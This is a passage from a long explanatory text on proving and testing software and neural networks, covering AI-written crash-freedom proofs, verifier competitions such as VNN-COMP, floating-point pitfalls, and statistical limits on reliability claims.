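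The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, often by altering earlier ones, and checks for crashes. Someone first writes a short program, the fuzz test's entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. This program may also contain assertions, which stop it if a given condition is false.

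A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. A fuzzer checks that the program does not fail on the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how researchers changed this to a claim that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not cover them all.

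Claude then wrote proofs of this claim for 239 entry points, and the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, checked them. Nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning, because a wrong proof would fail the check. The specifications came from existing tests, so they were also less likely to reflect wishful thinking than ones Claude might have invented. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

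No proof was possible for a program that could crash, so attempting one exposed bugs. Anthropic reported hundreds, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина. One was a counter in decompression code that could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, needed about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory to trigger, which helps explain why fuzzers had missed it. Others included a read outside permitted memory that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and a logic error that bypassed a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, though these do not protect anyone still running the old versions.

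The guarantee has other limits. It covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, so it leaves out faults like the tunnel's deadlock. The programs were statically linked, so each file contained all the library code it needed. They were compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in computers and phones than Intel's or Arm's, and ran in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed memory budget. The proof doesn't cover bugs that appear only on another processor or only because real Linux differs from the model. It also doesn't cover any library function that the fuzz test never calls.

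"Does not crash" is also only a partial specification. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would meet it. It is still a useful property for libraries that process untrusted files, since attackers often exploit memory errors. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is releasing proofs for programs that needed no changes, specifications for those it could not prove, and trusted components, and has invited others to check them. Most of the evidence for the project as a whole still comes from Anthropic, whose model did the work.

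Others are trying to remove some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, the processor design used in most PCs and servers. Like Anthropic's, this proof is about the compiled file, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Google DeepMind tried to prove stronger properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, in the proof assistant Lean, about the library behind the Signal messaging app. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the entire library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read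 earlier messages. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the whole process took four weeks. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved both versions insecure, which is some evidence that the specifications were not trivially true.

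AI has also made existing proofs faster to adapt. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with coding agents. The original took three person-years, although a port starts with a finished proof to follow.

As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove makes up more of the remaining work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer who had a model translate a program into Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but a proof about the translation applies to the real program only if the translation is accurate. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, similarly warn in Inc. Russia that developers who let AI write the specifications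 may get a false sense of security.

### The dispute over what program proofs establish

Some computer scientists doubted the value of program proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not because of the written proof alone. Errors tend to surface along the way. They argued that nobody will do this for proofs about programs, which are long, dull and full of detail. In their imagined example, a programmer gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", which they saw no good reason for the programmer to believe.

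They were right about the length of proofs. Their imaginary proof has 67 lines for each line of program, close to SafeJIT's 75. For the Anthropic project, Smith (2026) gives a total of 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) writes of a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

The main reply is that people don't need to check each proof themselves, because a proof assistant can do it. Its kernel is small enough for experts to study, and every proof it checks is a further test of it. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that several people have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Experts can therefore give the checker the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted for each proof. Mathematicians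 have started to rely on such checkers too. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could check it all, but the organisation that develops Lean expressed full confidence in it after running the checker.

The reply works less well for specifications, because a proof-checking kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. De Millo and colleagues also argued that specifications of real systems would be as long and complicated as the programs, and would keep changing. The seL4 specification has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. A specification can be much shorter than the program when the property is simple, such as "does not crash", but someone still has to read it and the model of the machine that it depends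 on. The best available check on both is probably a social process, public review by people with different interests.

James Fetzer made a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A running program is a physical process, he argued, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do. Only observation can support the assumption, which Paulson says always remains, that the hardware behaves as the model describes.

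The article provoked angry letters, including one from ten researchers who called it a distortion of their field. Many of its critics replied that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical machines. Structural engineers also calculate with idealised beams, and their calculations are still useful. The evidence favours this reply, which accepts Fetzer's logic and disputes only its importance. The assumption about the processor is the same for every program that runs on it, so manufacturers and millions of users test it constantly, whereas a programmer's mistake may affect one program and stay hidden for years. Fonseca and colleagues traced the 16 bugs they found to software, specifications and tools, and none to a faulty processor.

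By Fetzer's condition, anyone who calls a program "proved correct" without naming the model and the property has claimed more than a proof can support. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects by testing. He sells testing, but his experience fits what Fonseca and colleagues found.

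### Guarantees about running time

Running time is especially hard to determine from a program alone, because the usual description of a processor defines the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. A brake controller that computes the right force half a second late is still dangerous, so engineers of such systems need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on any permitted input.

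The largest-number program needs *k* − 1 comparisons for a list of *k* numbers. Working out how many seconds that takes is harder, because reading a number may take a few processor cycles if it is in the cache, a small fast memory, and hundreds if it isn't. Engineers can measure many runs and add a safety margin, but they may never see the worst case. They can also use abstract interpretation to track what the cache might contain. This gives a safe upper limit on the running time if their model of the processor is right, but the limit is often well above any time that occurs in practice.

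For programs in general, it may be impossible to find a limit on the number of steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Engineers avoid the problem by writing programs that are easier to analyse. Goodloe notes that guidelines for safety-critical software tend to forbid programs from requesting extra memory while they run and from using recursion, in which a function calls itself.

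A network of fixed size usually meets such restrictions automatically. The transformer needs more than 12,000 multiplications to do what the program does with three comparisons, but it needs the same number for every list, so no unusual input can make it run longer. Networks that skip layers when an input looks easy are an exception. In general, though, engineers can guarantee running time more easily for a trained network than for much written software, and they can do so without understanding any of the network's parameters. A network may even be faster than the program it replaces. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft fuel management, where a learned system might need far less computing power than a conventional one.

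Language models lose this advantage because the length of their output varies. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the whole network once for each token. Each run also consults all the earlier tokens. If the prompt has *p* tokens and the answer has *N*, the time to write the answer is roughly

*aN* + *b*(*pN* + *N*²/2),

where *a* is the fixed time for each token and *b* is the extra time for each earlier token that the model consults. Everything here is predictable except *N*. The model stops when it produces a special end marker, and when that happens depends on the prompt, the parameters and often chance. The same question can get a short answer one time and a long one the next.

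Developers therefore set a maximum number of tokens, which gives a worst-case limit on running time for a known prompt length and dedicated hardware. But if the model reaches the maximum before it has finished, the user gets an incomplete answer. Proving that a model will always finish within the maximum would require a proof about its trained parameters that covers every prompt it might receive.

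## Proving properties of a trained neural network

To prove a property of a trained network, an engineer chooses a set of inputs and a condition on the output, then checks whether every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, a computer can run all 16,777,216 lists. Most networks take measurements or pixel values instead, and trying every input is impractical even for a network that takes only two numbers. The 32-bit number format that many networks use has about two billion values between −1 and 1, so two numbers in that range can form about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 140 years.

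Neural network verifiers check whether a condition holds for a whole set of inputs at once. A verifier may return a proof that it does or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the condition. If the verifier runs out of time or its method is too coarse, it returns no answer.

### Bounding a network with two inputs

Consider a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and whose output is

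y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Suppose y must never exceed 2.5.

The approach that requires the least computation is the range analysis that also works for programs. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the analysis treats the two units as independent. They can't both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1.

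A linear relaxation keeps track of that connection. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which are easy to add up. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1, because that line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and runs above it in between. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out. The bound is better but still too high, mainly because the line fits the ReLU poorly in the middle, giving 1 at z = 0 where the ReLU gives 0.

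In a deeper network, the tool carries such bounds from each layer to the next, a method known as bound propagation. Any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower limit for a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest final result. Tools can also enclose the possible values in different shapes. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra, and notes that the choice determines the speed and precision of the analysis. Boxes are the plain ranges used above, while zonotopes also record which values vary together.

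To get an exact answer, the tool can treat the positive and negative cases of each unit's input separately. Once it fixes the signs, no ReLU remains and the network is a linear function of its input.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2x₁ | 2 |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

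So y ≤ 2, which proves the requirement. No lower bound would be true, since the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 2.

Branch and bound combines splitting with relaxation to avoid unnecessary cases. In this example, the tool first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 2, so the tool can close that case without splitting again. If the sum is positive, the relaxation still only gives y ≤ 3, so the tool also splits on the second unit, which makes three cases in total instead of four.

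A tool can also split the inputs. If x₂ is confined to a strip of width *w*, plain ranges give y ≤ 2 + *w*, so four strips of width 0.5 are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. This works well for a few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four parts makes 1,024 boxes, but cutting each of the 3,072 values in a tiny colour photograph into four would make so many boxes that the count has 1,850 digits. The tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. For example, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

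### Why the number of cases can explode

Each unit whose sign remains uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds can determine the signs of many units in advance and settle many cases early, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that this holds for the most popular architectures and properties. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but every known method that always finds one or rules one out takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them.

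The usual way to prove such a result is to show that networks can represent a problem already known to be this hard. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If true is 1 and false is 0, ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can have one such unit for each clause and subtract them all from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Further units can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that decides whether the output can reach 1 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

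This limit concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier. It is also milder than Turing's result about programs, because a ReLU network of fixed size has finitely many cases and a complete verifier will eventually get through them. However, Bollig shows that some basic questions about recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length, are undecidable.

### Ten requirements for a collision-avoidance system

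The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advisories took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft are at similar heights.

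A network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that such networks should have. One is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest (best) score. Another is that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest (worst) score. Their tool, Reluplex, proved most of the properties it checked, but it found violations of the one about distant, slow aircraft in most of the networks they tried, and a violation of a property about when to continue a weak left turn.

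Some of those early checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties. It tested four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 queries in total. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

A counterexample gives engineers a specific situation to investigate, perhaps before retraining, and a proof covers every point in a region of the airspace, which no set of test flights could do. But ten properties leave most of the table's content unchecked. They also concern single advisories, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. The 2026 competition added 50 queries about these networks, called "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four tools found a counterexample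 to every one.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. The organisers run all the competing tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the competition had 16 regular sets of queries and nine extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

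It won again in 2026, when 13 tools were tested on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million. The table gives results for the 3,373 queries in the regular track. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three, so it includes timeouts, crashes and queries a tool did not attempt.

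| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The best tool settled 94% of the queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 46%. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the best tool, which suggests that branch and bound matters much more for proofs than for counterexamples.

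These percentages depend heavily on the choice of queries. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, but only 123 of 200 about two vision transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters each. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most of the network's units unaffected. The transformer queries excluded any that simple bound propagation could already prove. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

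Some queries remain unsettled even with a generous time limit. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it failed to settle 2,994. He selected 60 queries of varied difficulty as another set for the competition, and the best tool settled 38.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks made of rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round nearly every result. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result, but in 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375 and 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999. The error occurs when the computer adds 1 to 15.0000029. Representable numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the computer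 rounds 16.0000029 up to 16.0000038. This makes the denominator too large, which lowers the result.

An error this small rarely matters by itself, but a network performs many operations, and the rounding also depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Manino and colleagues cite research showing that such discrepancies can invalidate many verifiers' proofs. A wide margin gives some protection. In exact arithmetic, the two-input network's output y never exceeds 2, so rounding errors of about one part in ten million can't push it past a limit of 2.5, but a limit of 2 would leave no margin.

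In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one. The 2026 rules required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. The organisers then ran the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted in full and overruled any claimed proof. If the output violated the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received its points, but tools that claimed a proof lost none.

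This seems to have made a difference at least once. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one query must have earned points both for a proof and for a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but can't determine, independently of the software, which verdict is right.

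Part of the difficulty is stating the question precisely. Until 2026, the competition used version 1.0 of a query language called VNN-LIB, which had no formal grammar and no way to say which kind of numbers a query was about. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a version with both, and they checked its consistency with a proof assistant. In the new version, the main part of the query for the two-input network would look like this:

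```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The query describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies every line. The word `float32` specifies 32-bit arithmetic rather than real numbers. The new version also allows a query to refer to several runs of one network, which is necessary for monotonicity because that property compares the outputs for two inputs. Engineers previously had to merge two copies of the network into one file. ONNX, the standard file format for neural networks, still has no formal definition of what a network computes.

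Engineers can also use tools made for ordinary software to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, engineers mostly have to choose between tools that scale to useful networks and tools that model the arithmetic accurately.

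### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, 86 of them from a single set of queries about sentence classifiers. The competition also counts missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, though these are less dangerous than false proofs. Another tool, Agate, had 955 wrong answers, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

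Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to detect, because the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a tool only if somebody finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT settled only 49 of 200 queries about another set of image classifiers, where the winner settled 160, and it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its perfect score deserves some suspicion, but the organisers had no grounds to reject it.

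Researchers have therefore built queries with known answers. One set uses networks built from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which are satisfiable. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. These counterexamples exposed eight wrong answers from NeuralSAT and the only one from α,β-CROWN in the regular track. Also, some results listed as "proved" are not proofs. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

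A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, as proof assistants already do for software. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that such a proof records every case the verifier considered, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that the verifier may have to switch off some of its shortcuts. They propose proving the property for a smaller network that merges similar units, then proving that the smaller network's range of outputs includes every output the original can produce. Their paper describes work in progress and does not measure how much this helps.

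The competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually. The need for them is growing because AI can now write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular track, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from testing. A checkable proof would let people confirm a result regardless of who or what wrote the tool.

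### What robustness around one photograph leaves open

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most verification research had focused on the local robustness of image classifiers, with proofs for networks of up to a million neurons.

Kaulen trained his classifiers with a method that makes them easier to verify. One of them sorts small photographs into ten categories and labels 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these photographs correctly, so making a network provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy.

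Without such training, high accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers, one of which had labelled 96% of its German test signs correctly. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 queries about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The 66.0% figure was calculated from 10,000 test photographs, and none of the proofs behind it covers a new photograph. It is a reasonable statistical estimate for new photographs from the same source. An operator could run the verifier on each new photograph if the application can wait, but a stable label could still be wrong, and a new photograph comes with no correct label to check against. Gross and colleagues could prove a result about accuracy over all inputs to the largest-number transformer because the correct answer for each list follows from a definition.

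Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. A slight camera movement can change many pixels a great deal, even though the image still shows the same chair. One set of queries in the competition covers camera movement, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 queries and refuted six. Each query allows any image whose pixels stay within the ranges that the movement produces. Many of these are images that no camera would take, so a valid counterexample may not correspond to a real view.

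Researchers sometimes model more realistic changes with a second neural network that generates distorted images, and then try to prove that the classifier handles everything the generator can produce. In 2026, several tools settled all 72 such queries about slanted handwritten digits, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to eight. The proofs are only as relevant as the generator is realistic, and nobody has a specification for realism. Randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, can handle larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

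### How far proofs reach into language models

Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because their attention mechanism multiplies together values that each depend on the input, and linear bounds fit such products poorly. The vision transformers in the competition were deliberately kept narrow and only two or three layers deep.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes DeepT, a 2021 method by Gregory Bonaert and colleagues, as a way to certify large transformers. These "large" transformers had up to 12 layers and classified sentences as favourable or unfavourable. DeepT could prove that a sentence's classification stayed the same when any of its words were replaced with listed synonyms. In 2026, some of the NeuralSAT team proposed ZonoGPT, a method for bounding GPT-style models. The largest network in that year's competition, VGG-16,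 has less than a thousandth of the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

The competition's own language queries concern two much smaller networks, classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with requests for medical advice. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the queries, generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and refuted the other 662.

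A proof here doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it holds whether or not the language model that produces the numbers places similar sentences close together. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in a 30-dimensional space that may not correspond to any sentence.

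## Statistical guarantees from tests and from use

When a system is too large to prove much about, or nobody can say exactly what it should do, engineers run it on a sample of inputs and count the failures. If there are none, they can use simple algebra to calculate how strong the evidence is that the system is reliable.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet in use, and an engineer draws *n* test inputs independently from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that comes to less than 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, and the engineer can reject that value of *p*. The largest value that survives satisfies

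(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. With one failure, it is about 4.7/10,000, or 0.047%. Few of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers would process 10,000 random lists without an error. A network with their average accuracy is wrong on 0.08% of lists, so it would make about eight errors in 10,000 lists, and its chance of making none is about one in 3,000.

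The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion

This derivation does not depend on how the system was built, so it limits both written programs and trained networks. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out the consequences for written software, such as flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

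Life-critical systems have traditionally had to show a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ limit on ten-hour missions fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait, on average, 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. The zero-failure bound requires about three times as much testing, with no failures.

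Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to under 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair also creates a new program, whose reliability engineers have to infer from earlier versions.

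Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli calculate that if shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any. Trained networks that vote may also fail together more often than independence predicts, especially if they learned from the same data.

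The argument has an exception for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The same test speed would not shorten testing for a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Later studies of software reliability are no more encouraging. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini also showed that if the only evidence is *t* hours without a failure, an observer can expect only about an even chance of another *t* hours without one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even the industrial standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, states that such testing can hardly demonstrate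 ultra-high reliability.

Driverless cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the average for human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

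Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the cars' death rate before they went on sale.

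### Sets of answers that are right nine times in ten

A bound on the overall failure rate does not show how far a user can trust a particular answer. Split conformal prediction helps by replacing the single answer from any trained model with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

The engineer sets aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did on it, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the *k*th smallest as a threshold, where

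*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the permitted rate of misses. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a clear photograph, the set might contain only "pedestrian", and for a blurred one, both "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

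This works because the score of the new case's right label is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000 scores, provided all the cases come from the same source. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If a model guessed at random among ten labels, its sets would also contain the right label 90% of the time, but they would have to list about nine of the ten.

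The 90% is an average over the inputs that might arrive and the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With a given calibration set of 999 cases, true coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. Coverage can vary much more between groups of inputs. In the test set that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for automated driving, 10% of the images show rain at night. If the sets contain the right label 45% of the time on rainy nights and 95% of the time in other conditions, overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

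Engineers can calibrate each condition separately if they know which conditions matter and have enough examples of each. They can't do the same for each individual input. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that when inputs never exactly repeat, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. The data contain no other example of exactly the same person or photograph, so engineers can't estimate how often the model is right about it.

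### Robustness with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing, which returns a classifier's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, guarantees local robustness around that image. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the most common answer has a probability of at least *p* (more than one half), it remains the most common for every image within a distance

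*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of their squared changes.

Altering the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. After a move of distance *d*, the answer's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. If *d* is less than *R*, this bound is above one half, so the answer still wins.

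For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. In a tiny photograph with 3,072 colour values, the answer would stay the same even if an attacker changed every value by about 2.7 steps out of 255, or a single value by more than half its range.

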